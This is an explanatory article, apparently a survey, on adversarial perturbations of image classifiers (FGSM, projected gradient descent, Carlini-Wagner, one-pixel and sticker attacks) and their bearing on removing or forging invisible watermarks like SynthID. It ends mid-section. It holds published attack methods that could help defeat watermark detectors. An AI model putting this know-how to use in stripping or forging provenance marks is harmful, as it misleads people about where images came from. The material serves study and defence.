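# Adversarial perturbations of image classifiers and what they mean for robust invisible watermarks

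## Images as numbers, image classifiers and invisible watermarks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-studied cases involve image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "fire engine". An attacker alters the pixels by an amount no viewer would notice, and the classifier returns a different label, often with high confidence.

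An invisible watermark, like an adversarial perturbation, is a small change to the pixels of an image. A company that runs an image generator adds the watermark so that detector software can later recognise the image as the company's own. The detector is an image classifier because it sorts images into two classes, marked and unmarked, so methods that fool other classifiers may also fool it. Whether they succeed depends on some arithmetic about images and on how people train these systems.

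### Pixels and distances

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels is therefore a list of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a single point in a space of 786,432 dimensions. If x is the original image and δ is a change to it, the altered image is x + δ, added number by number.

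Calling δ "small" requires a way to measure it. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

If a change moves every value in the picture up or down by 2 levels, its L∞ norm is 2. Researchers who rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 would write 2/255, or about 0.008. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

For the same change it comes to 2 × √786,432, about 1,774. Engineers often prefer PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which uses a logarithmic scale in decibels:

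PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of all the δᵢ². Here it is 4, so the PSNR is about 42 decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For images of a fixed size, PSNR depends only on the L2 norm and falls as the norm rises.

These measures can rank two changes in opposite orders. If a change moves one number by 200 levels and leaves the other 786,431 alone, its L∞ norm is 200, a hundred times larger than before, but its L2 norm is also 200, roughly nine times smaller than before. So an attack budget, the largest change an attacker may make, means little unless it specifies the measure.

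In *SynthID-Image*, the technical account of Google's watermarking system SynthID, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) compared PSNR and similar automatic measures with human ratings and found little correlation. They used PSNR to compare versions of the system, but relied on people to decide whether a mark was invisible. In one internal test, team members saw an original and its marked copy side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team generally aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Marks were hardest to hide in black-and-white photographs, logos with a few flat colours and smooth colour gradients, because these have little texture.

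### Scores, confidence, loss and gradient

A classifier is a mathematical function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. In a neural network, the pixel values pass through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step.

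Scores can be any size, so most classifiers convert them to confidences that add up to 1. The usual formula is the softmax:

confidence in class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores. Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and scores of 2, 1 and 0. The confidences are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the cat score rises from 2 to 5 while the others stay put, the confidence in "cat" jumps to 98%. Because of the exponential, a modest shift in scores can produce near-certainty. A figure of 98% describes the gaps between scores, and it is no guarantee that the classifier is right 98 times in 100.

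Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an answer is. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. With the original scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly. During training, software computes the slope for every weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for a very large number of images. The backpropagation algorithm finds all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, which keeps the amount of computation manageable even with billions of weights.

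Backpropagation works just as well when the weights are fixed and the pixels are the adjustable numbers. It then gives 786,432 slopes, one for each value in the picture, showing which way to change that value to make the classifier's answer worse. These slopes are useful to an attacker, though not for ordinary training.

### Encoder, detector and payload

A modern watermarking system usually has an encoder, which puts the mark into an image, and a detector, which outputs a score for whether a mark is present. Google announced SynthID for its image generator Imagen in August 2023. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) describes it as two deep-learning models that Google trained together, one for each job. The detector is "blind", meaning that it receives only the image in question, without the unmarked original or the text prompt that produced it.

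Detecting a watermark is a separate task from reading its payload, a string of bits that might record which model or which customer produced the image. Not all watermarks carry a payload, and a detector that also reads one is called a decoder. SynthID has one score for detection and another for each payload bit, and the sign of a bit's score gives its value. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 image. Many other systems have no separate detection score and instead read the bits and count how many match a known string, which works only if the person checking already has that string.

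Reading the whole payload is the harder task. If a decoder gets each of 136 bits right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it recovers the full string about a quarter of the time (0.99¹³⁶ ≈ 0.25). Designers can add redundant bits to correct the errors, but more bits are harder to hide.

SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, meaning that its encoder marks a finished image, whatever the image's source. A generation-time watermark, which Gowal and colleagues call "ad-hoc", instead steers the image generator itself, so no unmarked original ever exists. Google chose the post-hoc design largely for practical reasons. It wanted one scheme for all its present and future generators, whereas a generation-time mark depends on a particular model and may need its own detector. Detecting some generation-time marks also takes a lot of computation because it requires running the generator's process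 in reverse, and Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run several orders of magnitude more often than marking.

Post-hoc watermarking always alters the image to some degree. Some generation-time schemes provably cause no loss of quality, though they may reduce the variety of images a generator produces. Post-hoc watermarking also creates pairs of original and marked images, and an attacker who obtains such pairs can attack the watermark much more easily.

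### True and false positives

A watermark detector gives each image a score and counts the image as marked if the score is above a threshold, which Gowal and colleagues write as κ. The true positive rate is the share of marked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it flags. Raising κ lowers both. A true positive rate is nearly useless without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every image has a true positive rate of 100%.

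A system that checks a large part of the web needs a very low false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues report their main results at 0.1%, which would still mean a million false alarms among a billion unmarked photographs. They set the threshold after training and require a single threshold for every kind of edited image, because nobody knows in deployment how a given image has been edited. In their view, earlier evaluations often neglected this, which made the results look better than they should have.

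A company can also leave room for doubt. At its launch SynthID had three possible results: detected, not detected and "possibly detected".

### Everyday edits and deliberate attacks

People crop, compress and filter images all the time, and a useful mark has to survive this. Gowal and colleagues build the requirement into training. They write f for the encoder, g for the detector, and d(x, f(x)) for the perceptual distance between an image x and its marked copy f(x). The symbol τ stands for an edit drawn at random from a range of ordinary ones, and ℓ is the loss. The objective is then:

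minimise over f and g: the average over x and τ of [ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ]

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Read from the inside out, the formula says that the encoder marks an image, a random edit alters the marked copy, and the detector should output +1, for "marked". The same edit also alters the unmarked image, for which the detector should output −1. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average loss. The condition on the second line keeps the mark invisible by limiting the encoder's change to the image to at most ε. In practice, training uses a smooth ℓ such as cross-entropy, because the ideal ℓ, a count of wrong outputs, changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

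A larger ε makes the mark easier to detect after heavy editing, but also easier to see. Training for the payload uses a similar objective, except that the detector outputs the full string of bits instead of ±1, and each added bit makes the problem harder. Designers therefore must trade off robustness, image quality and payload size.

The objective averages the detector's performance over possible edits. Someone who posts a holiday picture gets whatever edit the phone or website applies, but an attacker looks for one that makes the detector fail. Suppose that 10,000 edits are equally likely and the detector fails after one of them. Its average failure rate is 0.01%, which is excellent, but it fails every time against an attacker who can find that edit.

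Gowal and colleagues describe the worst-case objective in words. With η for the attack budget, one standard way to write it is:

minimise over f and g: the average over x of [ max over δ of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), +1) + max over δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), −1) ]

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ η and d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The average over images remains, but each "max" replaces the random edit with the most damaging change within the budget. The first corresponds to removal, where an attacker alters a marked image so that the detector misses the mark. The second corresponds to forgery, where an attacker alters an unmarked image so that the detector finds a mark in it. The limit ε restricts the company, which has promised not to spoil the picture. The limit η is an assumption about the attacker, who may accept some visible damage.

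The change of formula makes training much harder because the designer can no longer just sample a few edits, and every training step must now include a search for the best attack on the current detector. This method is called adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues describe the worst-case problem as largely unsolved and write that perfect security is impossible. For SynthID, they enforce adversarial robustness only in settings where attackers have limited information and computing power, and they try to make attacks take a lot of resources.

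They therefore use "robustness" for survival under everyday edits and "security" for resistance to someone who is trying to defeat the system. Their benchmark covers 30 common edits, including rotations, JPEG compression and overlaid text. Its "worst" setting applies each edit at its greatest strength, but nobody searches for a change that defeats the particular detector being tested. A high score in that setting is evidence of robustness, but very little evidence of security.

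### The scale of SynthID's use

Gowal and colleagues reported that SynthID had marked over ten billion images and video frames across Google's services by October 2025. In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported over 100 billion images and videos. In October, gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reported a company figure of more than 180 billion pieces of content. These figures use different units, so they do not give an exact growth rate. Other companies have also adopted SynthID. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow.

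The invisible mark also has fewer other labels to back it up than it once did. Google's generators used to add a visible mark as well, but in August 2026 the company made it optional and kept the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Files also carry metadata, a record of origin stored alongside the pixels, which the new setting leaves in place (Ammon News, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermark*). But metadata is trivial to delete, and websites and editing programs often strip it by accident. If a picture has lost its metadata and its owner has switched off the visible mark, the invisible mark is the only label left.

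## What an adversarial perturbation is and how one is computed

Starting in 2013, a decade before SynthID, researchers studying ordinary image classifiers developed methods to find the most damaging change within an attack budget.

### The definition

Let C(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and suppose that this label is y, the correct one. An untargeted attack looks for a change δ that produces any other label. A targeted attack looks for a change that produces one particular wrong label, t:

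untargeted: find δ with C(x + δ) ≠ y

targeted: find δ with C(x + δ) = t

in both cases: ‖δ‖ ≤ η, and every number in x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Most papers on attacks write the budget η as ε. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and the last condition keeps the result within that range so that it is still a valid image. The classifier must also label the original image correctly, or some attacks would succeed without changing it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the easiest attack on the other 20% is to change nothing.

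Since a label has no slope to follow, most attacks work with the loss instead. If ℓ(x, y) is the loss on image x when the correct label is y, the two problems become:

untargeted: maximise ℓ(x + δ, y)

targeted: minimise ℓ(x + δ, t)

with the same conditions on δ. One can also turn the problem round, fix the outcome, and look for the smallest ‖δ‖ that gives C(x + δ) = t. The fixed-budget version tests whether a classifier withstands attacks of a given size, while the smallest-change version measures how close an image lies to the nearest image with the label t.

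Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones when there are many labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so an untargeted attack can succeed by producing any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. A watermark detector that only decides between "marked" and "unmarked" has one wrong label for each image, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

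### The discovery

It seemed natural to assume that a network that recognises a photograph will also recognise a nearly identical copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this is false. They looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would give an image a label of their choice. Finding the exact answer is very hard, so they moved the condition on the label into the quantity to be minimised:

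minimise c × ‖δ‖ + ℓ(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too high, δ stays close to zero and the label does not change. If c is too low, the label changes but δ is larger than it needs to be. For each value of c they tried, they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses gradients and an estimate of how quickly the gradients change.

The method worked on every image tested, for every network tested. The networks ranged from small ones that read handwritten digits to AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, and a network with about a billion weights. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels out of 255. Many of the perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

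### Hard cases

Random noise occasionally changes a classifier's label, but it is not an adversarial perturbation, because nobody chose it for its effect on the classifier. If an attacker generated a million noise patterns and kept one that worked, that pattern would qualify, but this is a very inefficient way to search. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to 0%.

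It is less clear whether a sticker on a road sign counts as an adversarial perturbation, because anyone can see it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign so that a classifier would classify it as "Speed Limit 45". To compute the pattern, they collected pictures of the sign at different distances and angles, and searched for one that lowered the average loss for the target label across all the pictures. A mask confined the change to patches that resembled graffiti, and an extra term in the loss penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier gave the target label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

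The result applies only to a classifier that received images already cropped to the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests in which the sign stickers did not fool the leading systems for finding objects in a whole scene, although Eykholt and colleagues report that they later extended their method to one such system.

The sticker exceeds any L∞ budget of a few levels, but it still counts as an adversarial perturbation if the budget has a different form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the constraint as δ ∈ S, where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. S can be a limit on a norm, or it can allow any colour but only inside given patches. "Small" in the definition therefore means "within S", and whoever studies an attack has to say what S is and why it is reasonable. Allowing patches on a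 stop sign is reasonable because drivers are used to graffiti and ignore it.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, chose an extreme S, in which only one pixel may change but it can take any colour. This is a budget in the L0 norm, which counts the pixels that differ. Their program used no gradients. It kept a population of candidate changes, each a position and a colour, varied them at random and retained those that moved the classifier's confidences in the right direction. It found a successful change for 68% of the images in one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, but for only 16% of ImageNet photographs. The CIFAR-10 pictures have 1,024 pixels and the photographs have 51,529, so one pixel is a far larger share of the small pictures. That version of CIFAR-10 also contains images already blurred, rotated or noisy.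 On the original collection, the success rates for three networks were between 23% and 35%.

The definition covers both a change to a single pixel and a faint change to every pixel, but the two expose different weaknesses. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network may be vulnerable to either one but not the other.

An image can fool a classifier without being an altered copy of another image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels or simple patterns and evolved them to raise a network's confidence. For handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, evolving each pixel separately gave a median confidence of about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 labels reached 99%. Evolving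 regular patterns gave a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. These images are failures of the classifier but not adversarial perturbations, because they have no original x, and therefore no δ to measure and no correct label y. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, classes them separately, as "rubbish class examples".

The definition works only if the budget is too small to change the correct label. If an attacker repaints a cat until everybody sees a dog, "dog" is no longer a wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues give a limiting case in which an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, from which no classifier could recover the label.

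People can sometimes see an adversarial perturbation, and it can even affect what they think they see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, using a budget of 32 levels out of 255, which is easy to notice. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked, for example, whether they saw a cat or a dog. The perturbations influenced the answers. To check that poorer picture quality was not the only reason, they also showed pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down. In another test neither answer was right, so the perturbation could only affect which wrong answer people picked.

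These still count as adversarial perturbations because a viewer with unlimited time would give the original label. Elsayed and colleagues define the correct label as the one people give the unaltered image, and assume the perturbation is too small to change it. That assumption is usually safe for a perturbation of two levels out of 255, but needs checking for one of 32 levels.

### The linear case

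The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper method by first working out what happens in the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If there are two classes, a positive score means one and a negative score means the other. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. With an L∞ budget of η, the attacker can move each number up or down by η. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves a number up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is:

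aligned change = η × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = η × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. Now suppose that all the weights have size m and that the signs of the perturbation are random. About half the terms are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n random terms of size ηm has an average of zero and a standard deviation of:

typical random change = η × m × √n

The ratio of the two is √n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has n = 150,528 numbers, so √n is about 388. An aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one, although both change every number by the same amount and look equally faint. To match an aligned change of one level, random noise would typically have to change every number by about 388 levels, which is impossible because pixel values only run from 0 to 255.

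The figure of 388 is an upper limit, reached only when all the weights are equal in size. In general, the ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Real weights differ in size, so their ratio is lower, and it would be 1 if one pixel had all the weight. But the ratio is large whenever a classifier spreads its decision over many pixels.

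Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% after they added a perturbation aligned against its weights with a budget of 0.25. They call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The classifier responds to the faint pattern that matches its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns.

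### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is often close to linear:

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + ∇ℓ(x, y) · δ

Here ∇ℓ(x, y) is the gradient, the list of slopes for the pixel values, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The slopes now play the part of the weights, so the best perturbation has the same form as before:

δ = η × sign(∇ℓ(x, y))

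This is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once by backpropagation and keeps only the sign of each slope. If three pixel values have slopes of 0.3, −0.02 and 0.001, the method changes them by +η, −η and +η. Even the value with the tiny slope gets the full change, because an L∞ budget limits only the largest change, so changing every value by η uses no more of the budget than changing one. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label t and reverses the sign of the change: δ = −η × sign(∇ℓ(x, t)).

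Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the perturbed version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same. The budget was 0.007, which is about one level of an 8-bit image in the units GoogLeNet uses. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints their figure of this example.

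The panda example shows how sensitive the network is, but no one could have uploaded the altered picture. Goodfellow explains that he and his colleagues changed the high-precision numbers in the network's input by too little to alter the 8-bit version of the image. Saving the picture as a normal file would therefore have erased the change.

The method also worked on whole collections of images, with larger budgets. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, a maxout network (a type of neural network) mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, a similar network mislabelled 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6%.

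### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method relies on slopes measured at the original image. As the image moves away from that point the slopes change, and a step that was well aligned at the start may no longer be. The remedy is to take many short steps and measure the slopes again before each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this refinement, and Mądry and colleagues studied it under the name projected gradient descent:

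xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α × sign(∇ℓ(xₖ, y)) ]

The image after k steps is xₖ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection that brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. With an L∞ budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2, five upward steps would take a pixel from 100 to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many starting points and keep the best result.

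The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, so projected gradient descent could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for each image were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks may exist. If projected gradient descent fails, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the classifier is robust within the budget.

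Measured robustness depends on whether the attack takes one step or many. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks with a budget of 8 levels. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overestimated its robustness by about ten percentage points. An earlier evaluation with the one-step attack was much further off, reporting 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. An attacker with that budget can make every picture plain grey, so the reported accuracy mostly reflected how weak the attack was.

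### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest-change version of the problem and examined each choice in the calculation. Their L2 attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × h(x + δ)

h(x′) = max( highest score among the other labels − score of t, −γ )

The function h measures how far the target label's score is below the highest other score. Suppose a classifier gives a picture scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and the target is fox. Then h is 2 − 0 = 2, and it falls to zero when the fox score equals the highest other score. The number γ is a safety margin. With γ = 0, the attack stops as soon as those two scores are equal, and with γ = 5, it can keep lowering h until fox leads by 5.

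The important improvement in h is its use of scores instead of confidences. Carlini and Wagner traced straight lines from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the target's score rose almost in proportion to the distance. The target's confidence followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and then very steep. For one loss based on confidences, the average slope was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one. No single value of c suits both ends of such a path, because a small c leaves the search stuck at the original image and a c large enough to get it moving soon makes it overshoot.

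To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, they also wrote each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. They tried different values of c and kept the smallest that worked. They then rounded the result to whole pixel levels and, when rounding made the attack fail, adjusted one value at a time until it worked again. Their altered images therefore still fool the classifier after being saved as ordinary image files, unlike the altered panda image.

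They also built versions for the L0 and L∞ norms, and compared the L∞ version with the two gradient sign methods on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. The table gives each method's success rate, then the average L∞ size of its successful perturbations in levels out of 255.

| Method | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100%, about 1 | 2%, about 16 | 0% |
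| Iterated gradient sign | 100%, about 1 | 99%, about 3 | 98%, about 8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, about 1 | 100%, about 1.5 | 100%, about 3 |

A single step is enough to make the classifier wrong, but almost never enough to make it give a label the attacker chose. Repeating the step brings most of the improvement. In the L∞ norm, the Carlini-Wagner attack adds a smaller gain. Its advantage is clearer in the L2 norm, where its perturbations were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. For random target labels on ImageNet, their average L2 norm was 0.96, or about half an intensity level for each of the 268,203 values in an image. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed the classifier's label for an ImageNet image by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

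The L2 and L∞ versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image on 2016 computers. The slower search is useful for finding out how small a successful change can be, but a few gradient steps are more practical when training requires attacking millions of images.

### Why the wrong answer is confident

It may seem that a tiny change should leave a classifier hesitating between two labels. The arithmetic of scores shows why it often does not. With two classes, the softmax reduces to a formula that depends only on the gap between the scores:

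confidence in the right label = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one. A gap of +5 gives a confidence of 99.3%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of −5 gives 0.7%, which means that the classifier is 99.3% confident in the wrong label.

Now suppose that the gap starts at +5 and that each level of an aligned perturbation lowers it by 5. One level brings the classifier to a tie. The gap keeps falling at the same rate past the tie, so doubling the perturbation to two levels makes the classifier as confident in the wrong answer as it originally was in the correct one. Random noise of two levels would typically move the gap by only about 0.026, leaving confidence in the correct answer at 99.3%.

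Real networks behave enough like this for the calculation to be useful. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased the size of a perturbation, the scores changed along straight segments, and the network gave the wrong label over a wide range of sizes. The panda was an easier case than the example because the network began with only 57.7% confidence in "panda", which is odds of about 1.4 to 1. After the perturbation, the odds were about 140 to 1 in favour of "gibbon".

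Adversarial perturbations often produce high confidence in the wrong label, but the definition does not require it. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops near the point where the wrong label ties with the original one, so confidence in the wrong label cannot be much above 50%. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker can get higher confidence by increasing the margin γ. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives 99.3%. Successful one-pixel changes to ImageNet photographs gave the wrong label an average confidence of only about 23%, which can be enough to make it the top label when the rest is divided among 999 others.

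The softmax also makes a classifier distribute 100% of its confidence among its labels, even when none of them fits. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect of this by feeding 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. It gave some digit more than 50% confidence for 98% of them, and its average confidence in these errors was 93%. When they replaced the softmax with an independent confidence for each digit, the error rate fell to 68%. The forced choice therefore explains part of the effect, but most of the errors remained, which fits the view that near-linear scores become extreme for inputs far from the training images.

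In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Such a network gave no digit more than 50% confidence on any of the noise images. It still mislabelled 55% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 61% on clean images. However, these units do not generalise well to new images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks on the same principle, but every version that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high error rate even on its own training images.

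## Why these perturbations exist, spread between models and resist repair

An explanation of adversarial perturbations has to account for their existence and for four other findings. Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect, so some directions of change must be far more harmful than others. A perturbation computed for one network often makes a separately built network misclassify the image too. Adding a single fixed pattern can make a classifier mislabel most images. After more than a decade of work on defences, the classifiers that resist attack best still make more mistakes on ordinary images than the best unprotected ones.

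### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these perturbations to the local linearity of classifiers, which lets many tiny changes add up when they all push a score in the same direction. This explains well why random noise has little effect, but it is incomplete.

A linear classifier can separate dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness. Its weights are all equal, which gives an aligned perturbation the greatest possible advantage over random noise, but a faint one still won't fool it. If dark pictures average 50 levels and bright ones 200, with the threshold at 125, an attacker has to shift every value by 75 levels. Linearity makes aligned perturbations efficient, but a small one succeeds only if the classifier relies on small differences between the classes. This leaves the question of why training would produce such a classifier.

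### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on faint patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a set S of allowed perturbations:

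useful: the average of y × f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: the average of [ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] is at least γ, for some γ > 0

A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it is useful on clean images but an attacker can make it disagree with the label on average.

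A feature can classify images almost perfectly and still be fragile. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture averages 0.01 above some baseline in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single number is nearly useless for telling the classes apart. But the average of all 3,072 has noise of only 0.1/√3,072, or about 0.0018, so each class's mean is more than five standard deviations from the baseline, and a classifier that uses the average is almost never wrong. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.02 toward the other class, about five levels out of 255, gives the picture the other class's expected average, so the classifier almost always mislabels it. The same averaging classifier was robust in the brightness example because the classes there differed by 150 levels instead of five.

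Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong. For each training picture, they chose a target label, added a small perturbation that made a standard network give that label, and relabeled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

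They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

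Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, what a person sees in a picture has almost no connection with its label, although the perturbation can add a little visible evidence for the target. The fixed targets avoid this problem. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats, and score close to zero. The 43.7% is lower than the other scores but more convincing, because the network achieved it even though the visible evidence favoured wrong answers. It must have learned something true about cats from perturbations that people can hardly see.

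In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same response in a robust network's last internal layer as a given training picture. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. So part of the weakness lies in the data, and ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the images contain few fragile features.

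This does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) conclude that there are two kinds of weakness and propose a way to measure how far a perturbation manipulates predictive features. People can also make some sense of these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images tested.

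### High-dimensional geometry

Other explanations start from the number of input dimensions. Only 0.4% of the area of a unit square lies within 0.001 of an edge, but 99.8% of the volume of a 3,072-dimensional unit cube lies that close to a face. If a classifier divides such a high-dimensional space into large regions, most points may be very near a border, whatever the classifier has learned. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends such arguments from untargeted to targeted attacks and reports experiments that support an effect of dimension on both.

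Photographs do not fill the cube evenly, however, so a statement about typical points need not apply to them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, therefore measured the regions of actual networks. They began with images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and worked out in how many directions the resulting images varied:

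effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

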